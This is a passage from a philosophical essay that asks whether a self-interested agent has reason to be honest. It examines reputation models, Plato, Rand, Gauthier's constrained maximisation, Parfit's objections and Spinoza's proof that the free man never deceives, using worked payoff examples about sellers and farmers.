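A dishonest seller of spare parts could proceed in the same way. If a lie about a part brings 5, a lie about a machine brings 80, and one exposed lie ends all trust, the seller should tell the truth about parts and wait to lie until someone asks for a machine. A clean record should therefore reassure a buyer only to the extent that a dishonest seller would have been likely to lie already. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the seller is honest, and that a dishonest seller would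 lie about a given part 40 per cent of the time. One true statement about a part then raises her confidence that the seller is honest to 62.5 per cent. If she thinks a dishonest seller would never lie about parts, it shouldn't raise her confidence at all.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same pattern across several models, in which people build trust, then destroy it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy leaves secret information unused for a while to seem ignorant, so that the target will act more openly.

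So the argument from reputation supports keeping an honest record, but not being honest without exception. A seller who can expect forty more periods has 800 of future trade at stake. A lie that brings 80 isn't worth losing that trade, but a lie that brings an extra 1,000 is worth telling even if everyone is certain to find out.

A reputation for honesty is also more useful in some circumstances than others. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) consider a patient player who tells each of a series of short-term partners what he intends to do. If the partners don't know which actions are open to him at the time, he can secure a high payoff by becoming known for doing what he says. For example, customers value a believable warning from a supplier who sometimes cannot deliver on time. But Fudenberg and colleagues also find conditions under which a patient player may do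 badly despite the chance to build such a reputation.

### Lies that nobody traces

As the chance of detection approaches zero, no amount of future trade is enough to put honesty in the agent's interest. Vanderschraaf examines this limit by giving the Foole a ring of Gyges that can make him look like somebody else as well as make him invisible. This "Invisible Foole" makes an agreement while disguised as his neighbour, takes the payment and vanishes, and the town punishes the neighbour. Someone who shops with a stolen credit card number is in a fairly similar position.

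One of Vanderschraaf's replies is that the ring may fail. If the town would never forgive a person who had used one, and the chance of the truth coming out in each period is high enough, the Foole should keep his agreements. This amounts to denying that the chance of detection is zero.

His other reply grants that the Foole may never be found out. People who keep getting cheated by someone they cannot identify may stop trusting anyone, including the Foole. In Vanderschraaf's model, each time a townsperson is cheated, there is some chance that he permanently loses patience and refuses to keep agreements with anybody. Under the right conditions, the Foole then loses more than he gains by cheating, even if nobody ever discovers that he did it.

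In the calculation above, *d* would become the chance that one more lie destroys trade in the whole town. With a *D* of 0.99, the seller's future trade is worth 1,980, so a chance of just over 4 per cent would be enough to make honesty pay. That might be realistic in a market with five dealers. In a large city, one more faulty machine will hardly matter, which is why Hume's knave chooses exceptions that do society little harm. Vanderschraaf accepts that neither reply is conclusive, because the Foole has no particular reason to expect others to be so unforgiving.

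Robson looks for harms to the deceiver that don't depend on being caught. He argues that people feel a great deal of guilt the first time they break their word, and that each later breach adds less, though the total keeps growing. If the guilt from the first breach is great enough, a person could become a comfortable cheat only by first doing something irrational.

But an egoist could accept a loss on the first lie to gain from later ones. Suppose each lie gains the seller 40 more than the truth would, before subtracting guilt of 60 the first time, 30 the second and 15 the third. The seller is 20 worse off after the first lie but 15 better off overall after the third. Robson's argument works only if the guilt is so heavy, or fades so slowly, that later lies never make up the loss.

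Robson warns that people whose guilt does fade will lie more often, which makes discovery more likely. He concedes that practice may also make them better at hiding their lies. But he argues that nobody knows in advance how lying will affect them, and that a careful person would take seriously the risk of ending up either miserable or reckless.

Robson also argues that successful cheats lose trust in other people. Having learned how easy it is to deceive a business partner, the Foole begins to wonder how often his partners have deceived him, and the more he gets away with, the worse his suspicions become. Unlike guilt, this distrust could trouble someone without a conscience. Still, if his suspicions are correct, they'll protect him from other cheats, and if they are exaggerated, he has a selfish reason to correct them. Robson allows that a person might do better to cheat in a society where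 cheating is already common.

He adds a possible answer from decision theory. If other people are much like the Foole, his honesty is evidence that they will be honest too, and on one view of rational choice he should do whatever gives him the best evidence that he will get what he wants. But most egoists would probably want to know whether keeping his word *causes* anyone else to keep theirs, and a secret act of honesty doesn't cause that.

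### Plato's answer to Glaucon

Plato would have thought these calculations irrelevant. Glaucon had asked for a reason to be just that would hold even for a just person whom everyone believes to be unjust, and Socrates tries to give one in Books IV and IX of the *Republic*. Vanderschraaf calls such arguments "justice-Platonist" because they claim that justice brings a good that a person cannot get any other way. For Plato, this good is a healthy soul.

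Socrates divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. A person is just when each part does its own work under the direction of reason, and unjust when spirit or appetite overrides reason. He compares justice to health. Nobody thinks life is worth living with a ruined body, however much food, drink and money they have, so it would be strange to think it worth living with a ruined soul.

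In Book IX of Plato's Republic, Socrates pictures a person as a human being, a lion and a many-headed beast joined together. He argues that anyone who says injustice benefits the unjust person is recommending feeding the beast and starving the human being. He also denies that escaping detection is an advantage, since punishment might have tamed the beast, and an undetected wrongdoer keeps getting worse.

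If this is right, neither an extra 80 nor an extra 80,000 is any compensation. But it is unclear why a seller who calmly tells one well-planned lie a year must have a disordered soul, since this person seems to keep appetite under firm control.

In a well-known 1963 article, the philosopher David Sachs argued that Socrates does not answer Glaucon's question. Glaucon had asked about justice in the ordinary sense, which means not stealing, cheating or breaking oaths, but Socrates defends an inner order of the soul. Socrates does claim that a well-ordered person would be the last to embezzle a deposit of gold or betray a friend but, according to Sachs, never proves it. One defence of Plato is that people ruled by reason love learning above all and want very little that fraud could bring them. That may explain why a philosopher would not cheat, but it gives less reason for honesty to a seller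 who does want the money.

Plato's argument also does not show that every lie harms the liar. He allows the rulers of his ideal city to tell the citizens useful falsehoods, as a doctor might give a drug. He thinks everyone should dread being deceived in their own soul about the most important things, but the seller is not deceived about the machine.

### Rand on faking reality

The novelist Ayn Rand tried to show that deceiving others corrupts the deceiver's own relation to the facts. Her egoist philosophy, Objectivism, treats honesty as a virtue that people need for their own good. In *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), her hero describes honesty as recognising that the unreal is unreal and can have no value. Rand argues that human beings survive by reasoning, which helps them only if it follows the facts. In her view, someone who tries to get money or love by fraud is relying on a fiction, so he comes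 to depend on his victims' failure to see the truth and has to fear the intelligence of everyone he deals with.

Fear of being found out makes a deceiver worse off. A dishonest seller has to hope that customers who know machines, whom an honest seller is glad to see, stay away.

Leonard Peikoff, Rand's student, developed the argument in *Objectivism: The Philosophy of Ayn Rand* (1991). He stresses that facts are connected, so no lie can stand alone. A seller who calls the machine sound must also explain away the service record, the mechanic who saw the crack, and the noise the machine will make in March, and each new story will conflict with further facts. On Peikoff's view, the liar is in conflict with reality as a whole, which lying cannot change.

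Tara Smith, in *Ayn Rand's Normative Ethics* (2006), emphasizes that deception is futile. Pretending that something is so, she argues, does not make it so. Calling a faulty machine sound, for example, does not repair it. In her view, people can get what they need only by dealing with things as they are.

But the seller never believed that his lie changed the crack in the machine. He wants to change the buyer's belief, which is also part of reality, and a lie can do that. To lie competently, he has to understand the machine and the buyer accurately and remember everything he has told each customer. He would lose touch with the facts if he deceived himself about the crack, but he may know them better than anyone else in town.

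Peikoff's point about connected facts describes many real frauds, but it applies poorly to a short lie told to a tourist who leaves tomorrow, because the tourist will learn hardly any of the connected facts.

Objectivists do not condemn every lie. Peikoff thinks it right to lie to a criminal to protect what is one's own, so the traveller who lies to robbers about the money in his coat lining does nothing wrong. Objectivists reject deception as a way of *gaining* something. Yet the traveller's lie is as false as the seller's and depends as much on the listener's ignorance. If faking reality were harmful in itself, it should harm the traveller too. Objectivists answer that honesty is a principle meant to serve life, and that the robbers, by using force, have removed the conditions under which it does so. The distinction is reasonable, but it rests on what the robbers have done, not on the nature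 of falsehood.

### The prudent predator

Critics of Rand ask about the "prudent predator", who works hard, trades fairly nearly all the time, and lies or steals only when the gain is large and the risk negligible. He resembles Hume's knave, and he is awkward for Rand because she shares his professed aim. Rand had argued that those who live by fraud survive only because other people produce what they take. Robert Nozick's *On the Randian Argument* (1971) objects that even if not everyone could live off others, it does not follow that nobody can. The prudent predator also earns most of his living through his own work.

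Peikoff answers that no one can trace all the consequences of an act, so people need principles to guide them over a whole lifetime. This resembles Kavka's reading of Hobbes, and it has some force against overconfident liars. But a principle can contain exceptions, as the Objectivist one does for criminals. The predator could adopt the principle of never deceiving anyone for gain, except for large sums from strangers who are about to leave the country. Whether the simpler principle would serve him better depends on how often he misjudges the exceptions.

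Another reply is that he cannot keep his dishonesty within such limits. Each time he lies, he practises ignoring considerations that he knows to be important, and the habit may spread to the rest of his thinking. Robson cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who similarly observes that a typical liar's distorted conscience leaves him badly equipped to resist the next lie. This is plausible for many people, but it is a claim about psychology. As Robson says of guilt, people vary a great deal, so the predator may be one of those who can stop.

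Objectivists can also deny that the deceiver gains anything. Smith understands self-interest as flourishing over a whole life, which requires more than possessions. On this view, a person who gets money by fraud gives up some of the independence and self-respect that would have made the money worth having. Rand similarly measured a person's good by the survival proper to a rational being, and she would not have counted a long and wealthy life of cheating as a success.

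This reply shifts the disagreement from the consequences of lying to the harm, *h*, that a lie does to the liar simply because it is a lie. If a tourist will never return or tell anyone, a seller who lies to them can expect to lose almost no trade, so honesty is in the seller's interest only if *h* is at least 80. For honesty always to be in the seller's interest, *h* must exceed every possible gain from lying. Plato could accept that, because he thought a corrupt soul was the worst misfortune a person can suffer. On a hedonist or desire theory of well-being, *h* differs from one seller to the next, and it might be zero for a cheerful liar with no wish to be honest.

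Better evidence about guilt, suspicion and habit would help a hedonist estimate *h*, but it could not settle whether a calm, rich and undiscovered liar is doing well, because Plato and the predator could agree on every fact about the liar's feelings and bank account and still disagree. Vanderschaaf's Invisible Foole, who wants only things like money and other people's labour, would regard talk of a corrupt soul as meaningless. He would admit the fault only if someone showed him that detection was more likely, or his future trade more valuable, than he had thought.

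## The case for becoming an agent who can be sincere

Unlike Plato and Rand, the philosopher David Gauthier tried to defend keeping one's word without relying on a particular view of what is good for a person. He also set reputation aside by supposing that the agent will never deal with the other party again. He argues that the agent would still do better if it could make promises and mean them, and that it can mean them only if it thinks keeping them is rational.

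In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) holds that egoism works well when an agent can treat its surroundings as fixed, but badly when other people are adjusting to what they expect the agent to do. A farmer deciding whether to harvest before the rain only has to predict the weather, but if he wants a neighbour's help, he also has to think about what the neighbour expects of him. This distinction gives Gauthier an answer to those who say that a seller should choose words the way a seller chooses prices.

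Gauthier makes two complaints about egoism. The first is that it may fail to give consistent guidance. Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, so whatever they do, one of them has chosen wrongly. Gauthier finds no simple solution to this problem. His second complaint, which matters more for promises, is that egoists dealing with one another can end up with less of what they want than non-egoists would.

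### Two farmers and a move to Florida

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier adapts Hume's story of the two farmers. One farmer's crop will be ready next week, and his neighbour's the week after. The first farmer is selling up and retiring to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet anyone from the district again. He has no particular feelings about his neighbour, and both of them know all this.

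Suppose a farmer who harvests alone makes 50, receiving help adds 40, and giving help subtracts 20. If the two farmers help each other, both make 70. If the neighbour helps and gets no help back, the retiring farmer makes 90 and the neighbour makes 30.

A straightforward maximiser is an agent who at each moment does whatever best serves its aim. If the retiring farmer is one, he will accept the help next week and then stay at home. The neighbour can work this out, so she doesn't help, and they make 50 each. The retiring farmer loses 20 even though he hasn't cheated anybody.

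The retiring farmer would like to solve the problem with a promise. Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and that the retiring farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance would convince the neighbour. To give one, the farmer must intend to do what he says and believe that he will do it. But he knows that he will have no reason to help once his own crop is in, and he expects to act on his reasons. He therefore cannot believe that he will help, and cannot sincerely say so.

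One might reply that 50 is the best the retiring farmer can do, given the kind of person he is, even though people with a future in the district, a conscience or a talent for deception would do better. Gauthier rejects this reply because being rational does not limit what someone can do in the way a bad back does. The farmer can return the help, and only his view of what he has reason to do stops him. If that view leaves him with 50 when he could have had 70, Gauthier thinks he should reconsider it.

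### Reasons from the whole course of action

Gauthier proposes that the retiring farmer should choose between whole courses of action. He can make no promise and harvest alone, which is worth 50 to him, or promise sincerely and return the help, which is worth 70. He would get 90 if he promised sincerely and then stayed at home, which could happen because people do change their minds. But he cannot choose that course in advance, because planning to break the promise would make it insincere. The best course he can choose is to promise sincerely and then spend a week in the neighbour's field, and according to Gauthier this gives him sufficient reason to go.

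One might object that the weight of a reason can change. The value of the whole course of action might matter most before the harvest, and the burden of the work might matter most afterwards. Gauthier answers that the retiring farmer would foresee this change. If he knows today that the burden will outweigh the value when the time comes, he cannot believe today that he will help.

A more stubborn critic says the retiring farmer should make himself irrational by convincing himself that returning favours is rational, because the belief would benefit him even though it is false. Gauthier thinks this treats action too much like belief. A useful belief can still be false, because truth does not depend on how people reason. The critic assumes that actions also have an independent standard, which is whether they make the agent's life go best from then on. Gauthier sees no need for such a standard.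 He would judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on the agent's life, including the promises it allows the agent to make. An act is then rational if the best way of deliberating would select it.

He doesn't think that every sincere promise binds. Suppose someone promises to meet an acquaintance tomorrow whatever happens, forgetting that she needs the time to prepare for an important interview. She should break the promise if doing so would only slightly inconvenience the acquaintance. But suppose a buyer offers $100 for an object that its owner would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to him, he should pay, even if he could safely refuse, because nobody would sell to a buyer who backs out whenever he finds that he offered more than he needed to.

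Gauthier distinguishes these cases by asking whether, when the time comes, keeping the promise will leave the agent better off than making no promise would have. By this test, the retiring farmer should return the help, since he will still end up with 70, more than the 50 he would have had without promising.

The test runs into difficulty when a promise turns out badly by chance. In one of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing, while going without help is worth 5. The promise looks worth making because it brings him 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 when he could have had 5, so by the test he should break it. His neighbour would get 10 if his help were certain, but a promise with this exception is worth only 8 to her on average, so she refuses the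 deal and gets 9 instead.

Gauthier answers this by considering policies. A farmer with a policy of making and keeping such promises can compare keeping this one with never having had the policy, and the gains from his other promises may easily make up for one bad harvest. But no policy could make it rational to do something so disastrous that the loss outweighed everything the policy had brought. Gauthier concedes that he has not removed every conflict, and he thinks no account of reasons can ensure that acting on those reasons will look best from every point in a person's life.

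### Promises that need not be sincere

In a footnote, Gauthier grants that "sometimes an insincere assurance will be effective" and that an agent may sometimes expect to do better by giving one. He limits his argument to cases in which sincerity serves the agent better than deception, which he supposes are common enough to be worth attention.

Gauthier's test applies only to someone who made a promise and meant it. A farmer who lied when he promised to help is following his plan when he stays at home. Suppose the neighbour would certainly believe a sincere promise, which would bring the retiring farmer 70. A lie would bring him 90 if she believed it and 50 if she did not. If the chance of her believing it is above one half, he can expect to do better by lying, and Gauthier's account of deliberation gives him no reason not to.

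The argument also concerns promises about future actions, whereas the seller with the faulty machine is making a factual claim. A seller who already knows about the fault can't sincerely call the machine sound, so learning to be sincere won't earn him the extra 80. It could help earlier, though. Suppose a tourist will order a machine only if the seller promises to inspect it and write to her about any fault. She can judge his sincerity in person but not in a letter. He makes nothing if he doesn't promise. If he promises and then finds a crack, he makes 20 by reporting it and 100 by hiding it.

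By Gauthier's test he should report the crack, because 20 is better than nothing. A straightforward maximiser would hide it, and since the tourist could tell as much in the shop, he would never get the order. (If she were equally good at detecting lies in letters, the seller would have an ordinary reason to tell her the truth, and Gauthier's argument would add nothing.)

### How well people must read one another

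In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier had already asked how good people's judgement of each other must be, as part of his answer to Hobbes's Foole. He compares the straightforward maximiser with a constrained maximiser, an agent disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who share that disposition, even when breaking them would benefit it more. To avoid being exploited, a constrained maximiser treats a known straightforward maximiser as the latter would treat anyone.

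Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning others can read their intentions better than chance but not with certainty. If everyone's intentions were transparent, constrained maximisers would cooperate with each other and nobody could exploit them, whereas cheats would have all the advantages if intentions were completely hidden.

His calculation puts the four possible results of a dealing on a scale from 0 to 1. Keeping an agreement that the other party breaks is worth 0, and breaking one that the other party keeps is worth 1. Dealing without cooperation is worth *u′*, and mutual cooperation is worth *u″*, which is more than *u′* but less than 1. The calculation also needs three proportions:

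- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one will fail to see the danger and suffer exploitation.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

Everyone can count on *u′* as a starting point. A constrained maximiser meets another with chance *r*, and with chance *p* they then gain the difference between *u″* and *u′*. With chance 1 − *r* the other party is a straightforward maximiser, who with chance *q* reduces the constrained maximiser's result from *u′* to 0. The average result of constraint is therefore

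*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*

A straightforward maximiser gains only by exploiting constrained ones, and so averages

*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*)

Constraint pays when the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The farmers' results of 30, 50, 70 and 90 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on this scale. If half the population is constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 1 = 3, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. The required ratio of *p* to *q* rises steeply when constrained maximisers are rare or when cooperation brings only a small gain. The last column of the table assumes that help adds 25 to a harvest instead of 40.

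| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed, if help adds 40 | *p*/*q* must exceed, if help adds 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 41 |

Because *u″* is less than 1, the right-hand side is always greater than 1. People who cannot read each other at all cannot raise *p*/*q* above 1. If they trust everyone, *p* and *q* are both 1. If each of them trusts a random half of the people they meet, *p* falls to 1/4, since both parties have to trust each other, but *q* falls only to 1/2. Reading people slightly better than chance may not be enough either, so experiments on how well people do it are directly relevant to Gauthier's case.

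The formula also treats *r* as given. The philosopher Maarten Franssen objected that this suits one newcomer joining a population that follows fixed rules, while Gauthier was supposed to show what rational agents would choose when everyone else is choosing too.

Suppose, in the farmers' example, that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. In a district where everyone else is constrained, a constrained farmer averages 66 and a straightforward one 58. Where everyone else is straightforward, a constrained farmer averages 46 and a straightforward one 50. Each district is therefore in equilibrium. The two dispositions do equally well when one farmer in three is constrained. If the proportion is lower, an egoist who reasons from the formula should remain a straightforward maximiser, even though everyone would be better off if they all changed together.

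An agent might escape from the worse district by asking what *we* should do instead of what *I* should do, which economists call team reasoning. Sugden argues in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that constrained maximisation has much in common with earlier theories of this sort about how people coordinate. Gauthier had rejected those theories in 1975, arguing that people could coordinate without departing from ordinary individual rationality. An egoist can ask what we should do, but he also needs a reason to act on the answer when he expects his neighbours not to.

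### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle in which nobody is owed anything, whereas the retiring farmer in the harvest case may seem to owe his neighbour something. A rich scholar will put a million dollars in a woman's bank account at midnight if he believes then that she sincerely intends to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is very good at discerning intentions. But the money depends only on what he believes at midnight, so whether she drinks the toxin at eight cannot affect whether she gets it.

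She would happily be ill for a day in exchange for a million dollars. But in the morning, drinking the toxin will only make her ill. Kavka thought that drinking it could not be rational at that point. If she knows this about herself, she cannot form the intention to drink it, so the scholar does not pay her.

Gauthier thinks she should drink the toxin. Her best available course is to intend to drink and then drink, and pouring the toxin away would be inconsistent with the intention that won her the money. He adds that, if it would satisfy the scholar, it would clearly be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night.

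A critic can accept all of that and still deny that drinking is rational, because unlike the woman on the couch, the woman at the table has a choice at eight o'clock. Gauthier objects that the critic leaves her having to outwit her own rationality to get what she wants. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

Gauthier's confidence is harder to share here than in the harvest case. But an egoist who is indifferent to his neighbour is in the same position as the woman with the glass, because he already has the benefit and only the burden remains. Anyone who thinks the retiring farmer should help but the woman should not drink is probably relying on a sense of fairness, which Gauthier's argument was supposed to do without.

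### Parfit's replies

Duncan MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument of *Morals by Agreement* in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate with others who have it, because this brings the best results one can practically get. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit attacks both steps in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*.

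He objects to the first that it would be better still to seem trustworthy and remain self-interested. Gauthier had replied that people are too translucent for this, but some people are better liars than others. In a district where half the farmers are constrained, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained farmer averages 56 and an ordinary straightforward maximiser 54. A straightforward maximiser who can fool constrained farmers 30 per cent of the time also averages 56, and one who fools them more often does better than a constrained farmer.

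Gauthier later dropped the claim that people could not deceive each other, and suggested that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would still outweigh the drawbacks. Parfit asks how this ability would benefit someone whose insincere promises work just as well. He can think only of peace of mind and a good conscience, which Hume had offered the knave, and he doubts that they are enough for Gauthier's purposes.

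Parfit mainly objects to the second step. He thinks a disposition can be worth having even though it sometimes makes people act irrationally. In his example, two men on a desert island can read each other's intentions perfectly. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The other protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted that it would be rational for the second man to refuse and die, because it had been rational for him to acquire the disposition to ignore threats.

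Gauthier later revised his view to require that the man still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit responds by changing the example so that ignoring threats once saved the man's life and gave him years he would otherwise have missed. Rescuers have also just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. On Gauthier's revised view, he should still refuse and be blown to pieces. *Assure and Threaten* seems to reach the same result, because its test for policies also counts benefits that the agent has already received.

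To avoid this, Gauthier could say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. Parfit replies that the argument for keeping promises would then fail. Being trustworthy benefits the retiring farmer while he is asking his neighbour for help. Once the neighbour has brought in the farmer's crop, the farmer would do better to lose his trustworthiness long enough to break his promise and leave for Florida.

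Gauthier can answer that a farmer who expects to lose his good faith after the harvest cannot give a sincere assurance before it. That seems right, but it covers only what the farmer foresees. If he makes the promise in good faith and later finds, to his surprise, that he could easily break it, he already has the benefit he made the promise to get.

Parfit also borrows a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer affect him and the robber will soon give up and leave. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier had argued that such acts are rational because they convince the robber that the man is mad. But if the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, burning the manuscripts achieves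 nothing. Gauthier must still call it rational because it results from a disposition that is good for the man to have, a conclusion Parfit finds very hard to believe.

*Assure and Threaten* is less vulnerable to this example because the drugged man, unlike the retiring farmer, isn't carrying out an intention he formed for a good reason. But this difference helps Gauthier only if having had a good reason to form an intention gives one a reason to carry it out, which Parfit denies. He sees the farmer's week of work in the neighbour's field as just an unwelcome side effect of a useful state of mind.

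Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with another objection, to the way Gauthier first argued for his theory. Gauthier began with the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected result for the agent. He then claimed that people who believed his own theory would do better, so it was rational, by the standard theory, to believe his. Kagan pointed out that the two theories are incompatible, so Gauthier's is false if the standard theory is true. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter that believing Gauthier's theory would be rational by its standard.

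Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as a starting point and argued directly for his own. Parfit thinks the argument still depends on the benefits of believing Gauthier's theory, which are no evidence that it is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only those named Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would be beneficial but false. Gauthier agreed that a demon could make false beliefs about rationality worth holding. He would probably say that his own case is different because he is proposing a better account of how reasons depend on aims, and the retiring farmer gains the extra 20 by reasoning well, not as a reward for holding a belief.

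Before the harvest, Gauthier and Parfit would give a poor liar much the same advice. Under Parfit's standard theory, the retiring farmer should also become trustworthy if he can, because this is the best thing he can do at that point. They disagree about whether it is rational for him to work in somebody else's field a week later. This disagreement could make a practical difference. If people can't intend to do what they believe will be irrational, a farmer who agrees with Parfit may be unable to make the promise. Parfit allows that the farmer might need hypnosis or drugs, which have their own disadvantages, but doubts that making himself believe Gauthier would be any easier.

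### Changing one's aims

The retiring farmer's difficulty comes from wanting only his own advantage, so he might do better to want something else. MacIntosh (2022) starts from Gauthier's test, under which the correct theory of rationality is the one that would best advance the agent's aim if the agent obeyed it. He proposes that an agent may rationally revise its aims when doing so serves its current ones.

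Suppose the retiring farmer comes to care about keeping his word for its own sake, so much that breaking it would be worse for him than a week's work. He can now promise sincerely, because he knows he will want to help when the time comes. Helping will then best serve the aims he has at that time, so it is rational even by a straightforward maximiser's standards, and Parfit's objection that the act is irrational does not apply. The change is also more stable, because someone who really cares about keeping his word has no wish to stop caring once the neighbour has done her part.

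But people cannot usually acquire a desire by deciding to have it, and the retiring farmer has only a week. The new desire may also work against his interests later. It will make him keep promises he would have done better to break, and if it extends to honesty in general, he will give up every profitable lie he could have told in Florida. An egoist should therefore prefer the narrowest change in his desires that will convince the neighbour.

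He would also no longer be an egoist in the strict sense, since he would have an ultimate aim besides his own welfare. An egoist can have good reason to become such a person, just as he can to take the robber-proof drug. Whether the change leaves him worse off depends on what makes a life go well. On a desire theory, keeping his word may now be part of his own good. According to hedonism, he is better off only if the extra income and the pleasure of keeping promises outweigh the work.

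### Gauthier's later view

In *Twenty-Five On* (2013), an essay marking the anniversary of *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier stopped describing rational cooperators as maximisers of any kind. He now thought they should aim for Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. When both farmers harvest alone, the outcome is not optimal, because each could have made 70 instead of 50. Gauthier concluded that it cannot be rational for each member of a group to take less than each could get if they acted together.

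In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's collected essays, Hurley describes this as a radical break. After decades of refining the theory that rational people maximise, Gauthier came to reject the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing". On his later view, cooperating is itself the rational choice in the harvest case, so the retiring farmer no longer needs a disposition or plan to justify it. According to the abstract of Gauthier's companion essay *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, the rational outcome requires people to cooperate in bringing about something they have agreed on.

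Browne (2017), in *Reason and Pareto‐Optimization*, describes the new theory as the view that rational action should *sometimes* aim at a Pareto-optimal result. The theory does not require unconditional good faith, since Gauthier's cooperators do their part only when they expect others to do theirs. They therefore still need to judge other people's intentions.

Optimality alone does not rule out cheating the neighbour either. If she helps and the retiring farmer then stays at home, he makes 90 and she makes 30. No available alternative gives her more than 30 without giving him less than 90, so this outcome is Pareto-optimal. Gauthier needs a principle of fairness to exclude it. Hurley explains that rational cooperators must not benefit themselves by making others worse off, and that they must share the gains so that the smallest proportional gain is as large as possible. The neighbour would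 have made 50 on her own, so leaving her with 30 violates both requirements.

A straightforward maximiser will ask why he should care about fairness when he already has the 90. Gauthier's later essays compare cooperation with friendship. A person gets the benefits of friendship only if he acts for reasons of friendship, and someone who keeps calculating what he gets out of it is not a true friend. Likewise, only people who treat having promised as a reason to act get the benefits of being true cooperators. Hurley notes that in these essays a person's own benefit has become only one of several sources of reasons.

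The comparison with friendship suits someone choosing what sort of life to lead, but it is less useful to a good actor. A person who pretends to be a friend misses much of what makes friendship worth having, because that depends on caring about the friend. The retiring farmer, however, only wants his crop in before the rain, and a neighbour who mistakes him for a cooperator will harvest it just as well as if he really were one.

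## The case that reason never advises deceit: Spinoza and Kant

Gauthier's argument gives a very skilled liar no reason to stop lying. Baruch Spinoza and Immanuel Kant had earlier argued that deceit is never rational, however skilled the liar and whatever the gain. An egoist can suspect Kant of changing the subject, because Kant denied that reason serves only self-interest. Spinoza is harder to dismiss because his *Ethics*, published posthumously in 1677, starts from the egoist's own premise that virtue is the power to preserve oneself, and concludes that a fully rational person always acts honestly.

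### Virtue as self-preservation

Spinoza's ethics rests on the claim that everything strives, with whatever power it has, to go on existing. He calls this striving *conatus*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* explains that he means an inner force that keeps a thing in existence, rather than a conscious effort or a biological process, since he thinks lifeless things strive too. Because of this force, only something outside a thing can destroy it. In people, the striving takes the form of appetite and desire.

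Spinoza defines virtue as power and holds that the more someone succeeds in seeking what is useful to them, the more virtue they have. He argues that reason demands nothing contrary to nature, so it demands that everyone love themselves and seek what is really useful to them. Most readers therefore count him as an egoist.

Spinoza's argument depends on what he counts as "really" useful. He thinks that the mind, so far as it reasons, strives only to understand, and that its highest good is knowledge of God, by which he means the whole of nature. One person's understanding leaves no less for anyone else. He also thinks nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason, because two individuals of the same nature who join together are twice as powerful as either alone. He concludes that people who live by reason want nothing for themselves that they do not also want for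 others, and so are just, faithful and honourable. He says he sketched this conclusion early to win over readers who think self-interest is the foundation of impiety.

A seller who lived this way would not be much tempted by the extra 80 from hiding a fault. Spinoza complains that most people can hardly imagine a pleasure without thinking of money as its cause, and says that those who know what money is for are content with little. But this would only explain why such a seller rarely wants to deceive. Spinoza makes the much stronger claim that a rational person would not deceive anyone even to escape death.

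### The proof of proposition 72

Spinoza modeled the *Ethics* on geometry, writing it as a series of numbered propositions, each with a proof that relies on earlier ones. In Proposition 72 of Part IV, he claims that a "free man", his name for a person who acts solely from reason, never acts deceitfully but always in good faith. He proves this by supposing the opposite.

1. Suppose that a free man, insofar as he is free, did something deceitful.
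2. He counts as free only insofar as he acts from reason, so reason must have told him to do it.
3. To act from reason is to act from virtue, which means preserving one's being by seeking one's own advantage (proposition 24). Deceit would therefore be a virtue.
4. Everyone would then be better advised to act deceitfully in order to preserve their being.
5. In other words, people would do better to agree only in words while opposing one another in fact.
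6. But that is absurd, because a thing is more useful to us the more it agrees with our nature (the corollary to proposition 31).

In a note, Spinoza considers the objection that reason, which tells a man to preserve his being, would advise him to be treacherous if that let him escape an immediate danger of death. He answers that if reason gave this advice to one person, it would give it to everyone. It would then be advising people only to pretend to join forces and have common laws, which amounts to advising them not to have common laws, and he calls this absurd.

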